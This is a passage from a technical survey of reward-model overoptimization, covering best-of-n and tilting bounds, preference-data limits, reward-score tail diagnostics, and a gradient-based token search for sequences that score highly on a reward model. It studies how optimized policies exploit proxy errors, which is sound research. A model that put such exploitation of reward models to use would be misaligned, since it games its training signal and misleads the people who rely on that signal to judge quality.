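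They also find that the best target for the judge usually isn't the true answer. Weak tilting moves the mean only part of the way to the judge's target, so a target beyond the true answer corrects more of the learner's bias. In the example, the true answer is 0.5, but the best target at λ = 0.3 is 1.33.

To check the predictions, Halder and Pehlevan sampled solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from several language models and had a judge model score them. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the solver and a general 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge, they found both an optimal number of samples and an optimal temperature. With a reward model trained to check each reasoning step, error fell almost steadily as n grew. This reward model raised Llama's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while the general judge raised it by only about 1 percentage point, so any decline from that gain is hard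 to measure. They call the experiments qualitative validations and do not estimate e, j or s for any real judge.

### What an average over prompts can hide

A smooth average curve need not resemble the curve for any single prompt. In another invented example, proxy scores are again standard normal on every prompt, and gold reward is 0.707u, except that it is 2.5 lower for every score above a threshold. The threshold differs between prompts. Let the share of prompts with a threshold below u be u²/25, for u between 0 and 5. For positive scores in that range, the average over prompts is then

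m(u) = 0.707u − 2.5 × u²/25 = 0.707u − 0.1u²,

the same quadratic as before. The average best-of-n gain stays within about 0.05 of the values in the first table, and peaks a little above n = 3,000.

On a single prompt, gold reward rises, drops by 2.5 over a limited range of n, and then rises again. About one prompt in six has a threshold below 2, so its drop occurs at or before about n = 44. More than a third have a threshold above 4, so their drop occurs only at n of about 30,000 or more. At the n where average gold reward peaks, many prompts are well past their drop and many others have not reached it.

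The scores that Gao and colleagues print for the riddle about something full of holes have similar jumps. The remark about tornadoes is still selected at n = 1,000, but a description of a bore hole replaces it at n = 3,000. The proxy score rises only from 0.897 to 0.900, while the gold score jumps from −0.34 to 0.27. These scores come from one set of draws, so some of the jumps are luck and would average out over repeated draws for the same question. They suggest that gold reward peaks at very different n for different prompts, but confirming this would require estimating each prompt's expected curve.

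In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues note that averaging can also add peaks. If a group of easy prompts peaks early and a group of hard prompts peaks late, the average can have several turning points even if every prompt has only one. In that case, they recommend examining prompts individually or in groups.

### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Inferring a mechanism from a measured curve takes two steps, and both can fail. The first is to recover m(u) from the curve. For best-of-n, dividing expected gold reward at n by n gives the average of m(u)uⁿ⁻¹ over quantiles u between 0 and 1, so the values for n = 1 to N are equivalent to the first N moments of m. The curve for all n would determine m, but a curve that stops at N barely constrains m at quantiles very close to 1, because best-of-n rarely selects samples from there when n is at most N.

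The second step is to infer a cause from m(u). Even if this average is known exactly, it could come from a smooth decline on every prompt, sudden drops at different thresholds, or errors that vary more among bad responses.

Formulas for other variables have the same problem. Aouad and colleagues predict that attainable gold reward grows like √(log M), where M is the number of preference comparisons, and show that this fits much better than M or √M. But between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by less than 3% of its total rise, so data over that range can hardly distinguish the two forms.

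Measurements other than the gold-reward curve could distinguish the mechanisms. A developer could draw several thousand responses per prompt, collect gold labels for the highest-scoring ones, and check each prompt separately to see whether gold reward declines across prompts or drops only on some. Repeated gold labels at different quality levels would show whether the proxy's errors vary more among bad responses. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of low-reward responses that score above each level. The plot becomes a straight line if the errors are exponential, keeps steepening if they are Gaussian, and flattens if they are heavy-tailed.

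Changing one possible cause at a time is even more informative. Gui and colleagues did this with a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When a reward model called Tulu was given both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no statistically supported decline by n = 256. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. When they masked the question but kept the conversation format, accuracy peaked at n = 96, again with no statistically supported decline. The change of format may therefore have contributed to the decline in the answer-only test, which the accuracy curve alone could not have shown.

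A similar experiment could test whether β reflects unfamiliarity. A developer would retrain the proxy twice, once with extra comparisons among the highest-scoring responses and once with the same number of extra comparisons among ordinary responses. If thin training data cause the decline in gold reward, β should fall more in the first case.

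## Upper limits set by the divergence budget and by preference data

Predicting the whole gold-reward curve requires knowing m(u), but finding an upper limit on the curve requires much less information. One limit depends on the policy's divergence from the reference policy, and another depends on the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy.

### The square-root limit

Let R be any reward, proxy or gold. It is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if, for every real number t,

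ln E₀[exp(t(R − E₀[R]))] ≤ t²σ²/2.

A normally distributed reward satisfies this with equality when σ is its standard deviation, so sub-Gaussian rewards have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's. Any reward confined to an interval is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the interval's length.

The limit follows from the result that exponential tilting maximizes E_π[R] − KL/λ, with maximum ln E₀[exp(λR)]/λ. No policy can exceed this maximum, so

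E_π[R] ≤ KL/λ + ln E₀[exp(λR)]/λ.

This is the entropy inequality. Subtracting E₀[R] from both sides and applying the definition gives

gain ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

The inequality holds for every positive λ. Its right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and therefore

gain ≤ σ√(2KL).

If the reward is normally distributed, tilting reaches this limit exactly. Applying the same argument to −R limits how far the reward can fall. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer chose the policy, so it limits gold reward whichever proxy is used. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed the limit.

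The constant σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose one response in a thousand has a gold reward of 1 and the rest have 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.032. A policy that gives only the good responses, in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats and a gain of 0.999, so σ must be at least 0.999/√13.8 = 0.27. A developer who used the standard deviation for σ would calculate a limit of only 0.12 on the gain.

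Thicker tails raise the limit. For sub-gamma rewards, whose tails lie between normal and exponential, Mroueh gives a limit of σ√(2KL) + c·KL, where c measures the thickness of the tail. An exponential reward with mean 1 has σ = c = 1. At 5.91 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, the limit for this reward is 9.3, while the best tilt gains 8.1 and best-of-1,000 gains 6.5. Heavy-tailed rewards have no such limit, as the construction by Kwa and colleagues shows.

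An upper limit proportional to √KL also allows slower growth, so it does not by itself explain why measured proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to √KL. Mroueh adds that if the reward's upper tail is at least as thick as a normal distribution's, the highest of n scores grows at least in proportion to √(log n) once n is large.

### A version that uses the optimized policy's tail

Mroueh's tighter version also uses σ_π, the sub-Gaussian constant of the reward under the optimized policy. It replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, for α between 0 and 1:

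D_α = ln E₀[(π/π₀)^α] / (α − 1),

gain ≤ √(2((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²) D_α/α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary limit. As α approaches 0, it becomes σ_π√(2KL(π₀‖π)), with the divergence taken in the opposite direction.

The improvement comes when optimization narrows the spread of rewards. Suppose a reward is standard normal under the reference policy, and normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 under the optimized policy. The gain is 2. The KL divergence is 2.32 nats, so the ordinary limit is 2.15. The reversed divergence is 8.81 nats, which gives a limit of 0.5 × √17.6 = 2.10.

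The new version does not improve the limit for best-of-1,000 on normal scores. The winning scores have a standard deviation of only 0.35, but σ_π remains 1 because their extreme upper tail still falls like a standard normal's. The gap below the √KL limit concerns a single reward and would be the same for a perfect proxy, so it cannot explain why gold and proxy reward separate, although Mroueh connects it with Goodhart's law.

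### Carrying the limit over to gold reward

For exponential tilts, Mroueh limits the gold gain to the proxy gain minus an overestimation term,

(1/λ) ln E*[exp(λ(X − E₀[X]))],

where X is the proxy's error and E* is an average under the policy tilted by gold reward. In the earlier case of a refusal, a correct answer and an overrated wrong answer, the proxy gain at λ = 1 is 0.50 and the overestimation term is 0.12. The limit on the gold gain is therefore 0.38, far above the true gain of 0.07.

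Substituting the formula for the tilt turns this result back into the entropy inequality for gold reward, so it holds for every proxy. The overestimation term can be negative, for example when the proxy is half the gold reward. To get a definite loss, Mroueh assumes that the term is at least δKL*, where KL* is the divergence of the gold-tilted policy from the reference policy. The upper limit then becomes σ√(2KL) − δKL*, which Mroueh offers as an explanation for the measured decline.

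The explanation depends on that assumption. If gold reward and error are independent and normal, the overestimation term is λVar(X)/2 and KL* is λ²Var(V)/2 (this calculation is not in the paper). The first is linear in λ and the second is quadratic, so no fixed δ works at every λ. This fits the earlier result that independent normal errors never cause a decline.

For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that proxy and gold reward differ by at most ε on every response. The gold gain is then at most

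σ√(2(ln n − (n − 1)/n)) + 2εT,

where T = n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) is the largest possible total variation distance between best-of-n and the reference policy. It is 0.25 at n = 2 and 0.99 at n = 1,000. The error raises the upper limit, because gold reward might exceed the proxy. The loss appears in the matching lower limit, which is the proxy gain minus 2εT.

A uniform ε also prevents mean gold reward from dropping more than 2ε below its value at any smaller n, because mean proxy reward never falls as n grows. But ε must also cover the rare responses that strong selection returns, so it may be too large for this bound to be useful.

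### A limit from the number of comparisons

The √KL limit is the same for an excellent reward model and a useless one. Aouad and colleagues add a limit that depends on M, the number of preference comparisons. In their model, a large stock of possible responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, regardless of its reward. The reference policy picks an admissible response without any information about rewards, so its mean gold reward is μ. The optimized policy also knows the results of M comparisons, whose pairs the developer chose without knowing the rewards or the prompt. If its average KL divergence is at most K, then

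gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the entropy inequality again. For the other part, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. Any other response has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels, so choosing it adds nothing. The gain therefore cannot exceed the mean of Z, the largest amount by which an admissible compared response exceeds μ, or 0 if none does. For positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − μ)) over those responses, so

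E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, the mean of Z is then at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of the KL divergence, and minimizing it over t gives the result.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and policy that come close to the limit. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once to learn their complete order. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the admissible ranked responses at random, or takes all of them if there are fewer, and returns the best. This is best-of-n with n ≈ e^K when there are enough admissible ranked responses. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}).

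Gold reward rises slowly with more preference data. If σ = 1, p = 1 and there is no limit on K, 500 times as much data adds about one standard deviation of gold reward. With 600 comparisons, the developer can rank 34 responses, and the best has an average gold reward of 2.1. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer can rank 774, and the average for the best is 3.2. The corresponding upper limits are 3.8 and 5.2.

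The paper puts the two limits within a factor of √2 of each other. This is true for large M at a fixed p, but the gap can be wider when p is small. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the formulas give limits of 4.2 and 2.0.

The upper limit also holds for noisy labels, where the better response wins with a probability that depends on the difference in reward. In this case, the construction ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. However, the proof is informative only for enormous datasets. When the noise scale equals σ, its bound on the reward lost through misranking falls below one standard deviation only after about 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The true loss may be far smaller, but the proof does not establish the constant for datasets of ordinary size.

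### Testing the limit on reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison dataset. The researchers split these into 300 pairs per prompt and increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest mean gold gain at any n up to 8,192, or at any strength of exponential tilting over the same responses.

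They fitted a + b·f(M) to ten values of M for each proxy size, label type and method. The table gives R² for some of these settings. About a third of the labels in the noisy condition differed from the noiseless ones.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | f = √(log M) | f = log M | f = √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
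| 0.6B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The data are inconsistent with growth in proportion to M or √M, but √(log M) and log M are too similar over this range to distinguish easily. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, the difference in fit between them is not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fits significantly better under both methods.

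The larger proxies may not follow √(log M) either. Every formula fits worse at 4B than at 0.6B, and the fit worsens most for the formulas that bend least. The 4B curve therefore probably flattens more strongly than the 0.6B curve, perhaps more than √(log M) does. None of the four formulas levels off, so the comparison cannot show whether a curve with a ceiling would fit better.

Proxies trained on more comparisons also received more updates. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made one pass through the data, so the proxy with M = 600 received one update and the proxy with M = 300,000 received 500. Some of the early improvement may come from the additional updates rather than the additional information. Training on the small datasets for more passes would help separate the two effects.

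The experiment does not test the model's mechanism. The test prompts were new, so the proxies' training data contained no comparisons of the responses they ranked. In the model, every response without comparisons has an expected reward of μ, so selecting among such responses does not raise the expected reward. All of the measured gain therefore came from generalization, which the model represents only through p, a rough measure of how much prompts overlap.

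The reported gains are also best cases, because the experimenters chose n using gold scores on the test prompts. The gold scores were not normally distributed either. They had a longer lower tail than upper tail on all four prompts that the paper examines. The agreement in shape is still useful because developers can expect steadily diminishing returns from more comparisons. It is also a simple pattern, whereas Gao and colleagues found only irregular trends in α and β.

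### Why the constructed proxy produces a plateau

Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow like log(pM) and warn that a larger budget risks overoptimization, but that risk does not arise in the setting of their theorem. Their proxy is the posterior mean of each response's gold reward given all the comparisons. Since the prompt carries no information about rewards, any policy that uses only the comparisons and the prompt has the same expected proxy reward and expected gold reward. A larger K lets the optimizer choose from more policies, so its expected proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can its expected gold reward. Both level off once the optimizer has used all the information in the comparisons.

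A reward model trained in the usual way need not be a posterior mean. For example, a model might fit a separate score to every response by maximum likelihood. If a response won its only comparison, against an opponent with no other comparisons, the fit can raise its score above the opponent's without limit, but the posterior mean of the response's reward is at most 0.56σ above average. A response that won most of many comparisons could have a lower fitted score but a much higher expected reward, so m(u) would fall at the highest scores. Regularization and generalization across responses reduce this problem, but neither makes the score a posterior mean.

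### When optimizing is worse than doing nothing

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse a similar selection problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, an agent knows exactly which outcomes each of its policies would produce and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines: the true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward, and the true reward that results when a capable agent optimizes an arbitrary reward function.

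Their simplest case has safe and unsafe outcomes. Suppose an ordinary policy leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time, but only one outcome in a thousand is safe. An agent that optimizes an arbitrary reward then reaches a safe outcome 0.1% of the time. To raise this to a threshold of 50%, the proxy must carry at least

(1/a) × KL(50%‖0.1%)

bits of information about the true reward, where a is the chance that a given outcome is attainable and the divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions. The divergence is 4.0 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. The factor 1/a arises because the designer must identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable.

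The two models make different assumptions about how a policy chosen without information about rewards compares with one that optimizes an arbitrary reward. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, both get an average reward of μ because admissibility and reward are independent, so optimizing a useless proxy does not lower the average reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that ordinary policies do far better than policies that optimize an arbitrary reward. In their example, a robot with random controls falls over and does no harm, but a highly capable robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world.

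Using a posterior-mean proxy does not prevent this problem. Marklund and colleagues first prove their theorem for such proxies and then extend it to others. In their model, if an ordinary policy would lead to an outcome, that is evidence that the outcome is safe, but the designer fixes the proxy without this evidence. The proxy is therefore correct on average about the outcome that the agent selects but too low for the outcomes of ordinary policies, so proxy reward can rise while true reward falls.

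Weak optimization can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, tilting toward some proxy at some positive strength improves on the best uninformed policy, provided that the uninformed policies being tilted sometimes differ in true value. Their proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise, which has positive covariance with the true reward before any tilting. The theorem shows that true reward rises at first, but not by how much or over what range of tilt strengths.

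A divergence budget also limits the damage. In the example, a fall from 90% safe to 0.1% safe requires at least 2.3 nats, only the divergence of best-of-26 sampling. A moderate budget therefore does not rule out the fall, but an outcome that ordinary policies almost never reach would require far more divergence.

The information requirement depends heavily on attainability. The main theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. In an extension, Marklund and colleagues group similar outcomes and let the designer generalize perfectly within each group. They argue that 1/a stays large if similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together. If the agent could reach some member of almost every group, a would be close to 1, and the minimum in the example would drop to about 4 bits.

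For language models, the gap between the baselines depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n with an arbitrary score returns responses that are as good on average as the reference policy's, so the baselines coincide, as Aouad and colleagues assume. A policy that can produce any text could do much worse with an arbitrary score, because most possible strings are nonsense. Marklund and colleagues' assumption is therefore more plausible for reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty than for best-of-n.

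## What reward-model scores and errors look like in practice

In these models, the gold-reward curve depends on the distribution of proxy scores, the distribution of errors, and the values at high u of m(u), the average gold reward at proxy score u. Anyone with a reward model can plot the proxy scores of a large sample of responses. Plotting the errors also requires a gold label for every response, and measuring m(u) at high u requires gold labels for responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Most published measurements therefore cover only the proxy scores.

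### Judging a tail from a sample

A normal probability plot shows the sorted scores against the corresponding quantiles of a standard normal distribution. Normal scores fall on a straight line, and if the upper end bends upwards, the tail is heavier than normal. Using exponential quantiles instead tests for heavy tails more directly. The slope then keeps increasing if the tail is heavier than any exponential, and flattens if it is thinner than exponential.

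The Hill estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of each of the top k scores to the (k+1)th-highest score. If scores exceed u with probability proportional to u⁻ᵃ, the estimate stays near 1/a as k varies. For light tails, it falls towards 0 as k shrinks to include only the most extreme scores.

That drift can be slow enough to mislead. For standard normal scores, the estimator gives about 0.21 for the top 5% and 0.10 even for the top 1 in 300 (calculated here for illustration). The estimate also depends on where the scale's zero is, and reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score lowers the estimate for the top 5% from 0.21 to 0.06.

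### Mostly Gaussian tails, as far as samples reach

Kwa and colleagues applied these diagnostics to two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, then 16,000 shorter texts that a Llama chat model generated by continuing five random tokens. The table lists their results along with the per-prompt measurements by Li and colleagues (fourth row) and Faria and Smith (last row).

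| Reward model | Texts scored | Sample size | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | 30,000 | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B | Random tokens | 30,000 | Slight right skew, heavier than normal |
| Starling 7B | Llama continuations | 16,000 | Left skew, otherwise close to normal |
| Skywork 8B | Completions of a partial mathematics solution | 5,000 for each of two | Irregular body, Gaussian top fifth |
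| Tülu 3 8B | Solutions to a grade-school problem | 1,024 for each of nine | Two humps, each roughly Gaussian |

The second row is ambiguous. One outlier in the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues consider this consistent with a light tail. A stable value of 0.20 would usually suggest a power law with exponent 5, but normally distributed scores can give similar values, so the estimate doesn't show which kind of tail the scores have. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts, where the exponential plot flattened and the Hill estimate never stabilized, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

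None of those texts answers a prompt, whereas best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. The last two rows are closer to that. Li and colleagues plotted distributions whose bodies were often skewed or had several peaks, but their Gaussian fits to the top fifth had R² values above 0.995. If the tail were exponential, a truncated Gaussian fitted to it in a quantile plot would reach only about 0.975, by a calculation that is not in their paper, so the data favour a Gaussian tail over an exponential one.

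A two-hump distribution can also have a Gaussian upper tail, because nearly all the top scores usually come from one hump. Faria and Smith found two humps with all three of their reward models. They suspect that training on preferred and rejected responses pushes scores into two clusters, and that each cluster is normal because a network adds up billions of terms. The argument for normality is weak, because the central limit theorem does not cover terms that depend strongly on one another. Their histograms do not show whether the humps separate right answers from wrong ones, because correct solutions are not labeled.

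All five samples are too small to show the scores that strong optimization reaches. The highest of 16,000 normal scores averages 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, while a tilted policy at 20 nats would average 6.3. An exploitable error that occurs once in 100,000 responses has an 85% chance of being absent from a sample of 16,000, yet a trained policy could produce it every time at a divergence of 11.5 nats.

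### Searching for high scores directly

Kwa and colleagues searched for sequences that sampling doesn't reach, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise a score. They ran it for 1,000 steps on sequences of 133 tokens. The best sequence had a Starling score of 2.2377 and a log probability of −1,339.70 under the Llama model, which averages to a probability of about one in 24,000 per token.

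Suppose a policy copies Llama 99% of the time and outputs this sequence the other 1%. With α = 0.01 and q for the sequence's original probability, the divergence is approximately

α ln(α/q) = 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The paper states this result, but its printed expression has the wrong sign on 1,339.70 and would give a negative divergence. The printed reward calculation has a similar sign error. It subtracts 0.3329 from 2.2377, which would make the gain 0.0190, but the stated gain of 0.0257 requires a base reward of −0.3329. The reward gain per nat is 0.0019 using the stated gain and 0.0014 using the printed subtraction.

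Keeping only the top 1 in 630,000 responses also produces a divergence of 13.35 nats, but if scores are normal, it raises the average by nearly five standard deviations, far more than the search did. The search therefore found nothing like the policies in the heavy-tail theorem, which gain a large reward with almost no divergence.

Using the sequence more or less often would hardly change the reward gained per nat of KL divergence. If a sequence scores R above the base and has log probability −L, this gain is roughly R/L whenever L is large. For a gain of one unit per nat, this sequence would have needed to score more than 1,300 above the base.

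But the search maximized only the score, regardless of how likely Llama was to write the sequences. A search for high R/L would be a better test. Many similar sequences might also share one exploit, such as a repeated phrase, and their combined probability could be much higher than that of any one of them. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out a heavy enough tail somewhere in the space of sequences.

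### Gold reward among high scorers

At large n, nearly all best-of-n winners come from a thin slice of the highest scores, so experiments on problems with known answers measure m(u) at the top of the score range. Faria and Smith ran best-of-1,024 with the Tülu 3 reward model on five benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 53.5%, compared with 62.3% for a majority vote that ignored the scores. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, best-of-1,024 reached 31.6% and the majority vote 49.4%.

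The selected responses were still better than average, since a single response was correct about 43% of the time (inferred from the relative gain reported for the paper's own method), but accuracy had fallen from its peak at a smaller n. Accuracy also fell on grade-school problems with a reward model trained on pairs labelled by correctness, though the decline began at a larger n. Under best-of-n, accuracy can fall as n grows only if m(u) falls somewhere.

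Errors can be much rarer when selection keeps a larger share of the samples. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) ranks recordings of robots attempting tasks by the final score from each of several evaluators and keeps the top 10%. All the recordings kept using an evaluator called Robometer showed a fully completed task, compared with 93% for RoboReward, 87% for the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol, and 47% for a random selection.

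The success rate in a top tenth like this is weak evidence of how well stronger selection would work. If the highest-scoring 1% of recordings were all failures and the next 9% all successes, the top tenth would still be 90% successes, but best-of-100 would return a failure about 63% of the time. The recordings also came from a fixed collection, so no policy had been trained to exploit the evaluators.

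Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the start of the gold-reward curve from human labels. They use collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people have rated. In most tests, one rater's scores serve as the proxy and the average of the other ratings as gold reward; in another, GPT-4o supplies the proxy. In terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, their forecast under exponential tilting is

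gain ≈ A·d + B·d².

Let Z be the proxy score rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and J be gold reward minus its mean. Then

A = √2 E₀[JZ] and B = E₀[JZ²] − (2/3) E₀[JZ] E₀[Z³].

This is the small-divergence expansion of an exact tilt, where A is the slope at the origin and B is the curvature. If B is negative, the gain starts to level off.

They fitted A and B on 30% of the items and predicted the curve on the rest, repeating the split 50 times. The two-term forecast had lower error than A·d alone on every collection. It was also competitive with estimating m(u) directly by averaging within score bins, fitting a smooth curve, or fitting a curve that never decreases. The last method cannot predict overoptimization, because overoptimization requires m(u) to decrease somewhere.

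The test covers only divergences up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19. The results therefore support the local theory but don't cover the region where measured curves turn down. Choi and colleagues therefore treat a negative B only as a sign of levelling off, not as a forecast of decline. A model they trained with direct preference optimization gained about half as much as an exact tilt would have at the same divergence.

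Ordinary reward-model benchmarks give even less information about the top. They report the share of response pairs a model ranks correctly, usually over responses from many sources. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) points out that this share can mislead when the responses differ from those the policy produces in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that ranking accuracy treats all mistakes as harmful, although mistakes differ in how they affect training.

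*WildReward* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on real user conversations is well calibrated. After rescaling, its confidence in a pairwise choice differs from its accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average, and its accuracy is higher when the two responses' scores are further apart. But responses near the top of the scale have similar scores, so keeping only pairs with large score differences removes the comparisons that matter most in strong selection.

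### Which mistakes at the top are costly

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimization comes mainly from mistakes about high-quality responses. In their model, gold reward is a response's quality rank, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy rearranges those ranks without changing their distribution. The divergence of a tilted policy then depends only on λ. Its mean gold reward, which here equals its win rate, is a weighted average of m(u), the mean gold reward at proxy score u. The weights are proportional to exp(λu), so mistakes at high u dominate as λ grows.

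The size of the decline depends on which responses rank highest. The table applies their formula to three arrangements. The first two are of a type they consider, and the third is new here. All the numbers are illustrative calculations.

| Mistake in the proxy | Highest win rate | KL at that point | Win rate as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% in reverse order | 92.5% | 2.3 nats | 90% |
| Best 50% in reverse order | 63% | 0.6 nats | 50% |
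| Worst 1% ranked above all others | 82% | 1.4 nats | 1% |

Optimizing against a proxy that cannot tell excellent responses from very good ones loses little true reward, because even the proxy's worst choice is very good. True reward falls severely if the proxy gives top scores to even a few terrible responses. The harm from an error therefore depends on where the misjudged response falls on the proxy's scale, not on the gold scale.

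The model also assumes that equally good responses to a prompt always receive the same proxy score. It therefore excludes proxies that give the longer of two equally good answers a higher score, along with most other errors tied to length or style.

Their experiments use rubrics, lists of criteria that a second model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by looking for differences between two strong responses. Refining with one pair from a stronger model instead of a weaker one raised the trained policy's win rate against a fixed competitor from 22.4% to 26.5% on health questions and from 39.1% to 42.2% on finance. On one general set, it rose only from 32.8% to 33.1%. With 1,000 health prompts, each health win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the health comparison alone is modest evidence.

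Using four varied pairs from strong models raised the health win rate to 34.4%, and Zhang and colleagues report less overoptimization in longer training runs. Using more pairs also refines the rubric further, so better discrimination among top responses may not account for all of this larger gain.

Scores with a maximum have the lightest possible tail, but they can still fail to distinguish among good responses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines groups of four responses from late in training. One 8-billion-parameter judge, which had been accurate on a fixed test set, gave nearly constant scores within every sampled group, with many above 0.95. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores and trained the policy that an outside evaluator rated best. The sample contained only eight groups per judge.

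### Errors that the scores do not reveal

Kwa and colleagues regard light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed error. They mention one exception, which they do not expect in practice: gold reward and error could both be heavy-tailed but cancel in the sum. This could happen whenever a reward model fails to penalize rare, disastrous responses. A response with a gold reward of −1,000 and an ordinary proxy score of 1 has an error of 1,001, so the errors can have a very heavy tail while the scores look light-tailed. Selecting for high scores increases the harm only if such responses are more common at high scores, which a plot of the scores cannot show.

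The shape of the scores also doesn't show whether error is independent of gold reward. The repeated ratings give a partial test. If error and gold reward were uncorrelated, A would depend only on the variances of the gold and proxy scores. Forecasts based on this assumption were less accurate than those that used the measured covariance and curvature. Part of the difference may come from the curvature term, and part from raters using the scale differently. A rater who spreads scores too widely overrates good items and underrates bad ones.

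Gold labels can hide errors too. In the rubric experiments, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final responses. They chose the same model for both tasks to avoid a mismatch of preferences, but this means that any bias GPT-4.1 has is counted as quality.

A gold model that shares errors with the proxy can greatly overstate the gain in true reward. In an invented Gaussian example, let true reward have variance 1, and let the proxy add two independent errors of variance 0.5, only one of which the gold model shares. Best-of-1,000 sampling raises the proxy score by 4.58 and true reward by 2.29. The gold score rises by 3.44 because it includes half of the proxy's gain from error.

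## When correct and incorrect answers have different score tails

In mathematics and programming, an answer is often simply right or wrong. Gold reward is then 1 or 0, and its average is the success rate. Let p be the probability that one response from the reference policy is correct. A perfect selector returns a correct answer whenever the n responses include one, so it fails only if all n are wrong. Its success rate is

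1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is 51% at n = 14 and 99% at n = 90. A perfect selector would pick a correct answer whenever one is sampled. A proof checker comes close to this, but a learned reward model does not, because it scores some wrong answers above correct ones.

### A contest between two maxima

Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada model this comparison in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. If each answer is correct with probability p, then for large n a pool contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The model uses extreme value theory to approximate the best score in each group.

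If the gap between the highest correct score and the highest incorrect score grows without limit relative to their random spread, the success rate goes to 1 when the correct score is higher and to 0 when the incorrect score is higher. If the gap stays comparable to the spread, the success rate settles between 0 and 1. The paper calls this case the critical phase.

The same three regimes follow from m(u), which is here the share of correct answers among responses that score u. By Bayes' rule,

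m(u) = p f_c(u) / (p f_c(u) + (1 − p) f_w(u)),

where f_c and f_w are the score densities of correct and wrong answers. The success rate at large n approaches the value of m at the very top, which depends on the ratio f_c/f_w there. A heavy tail is therefore harmless if the correct answers have the heavier one.

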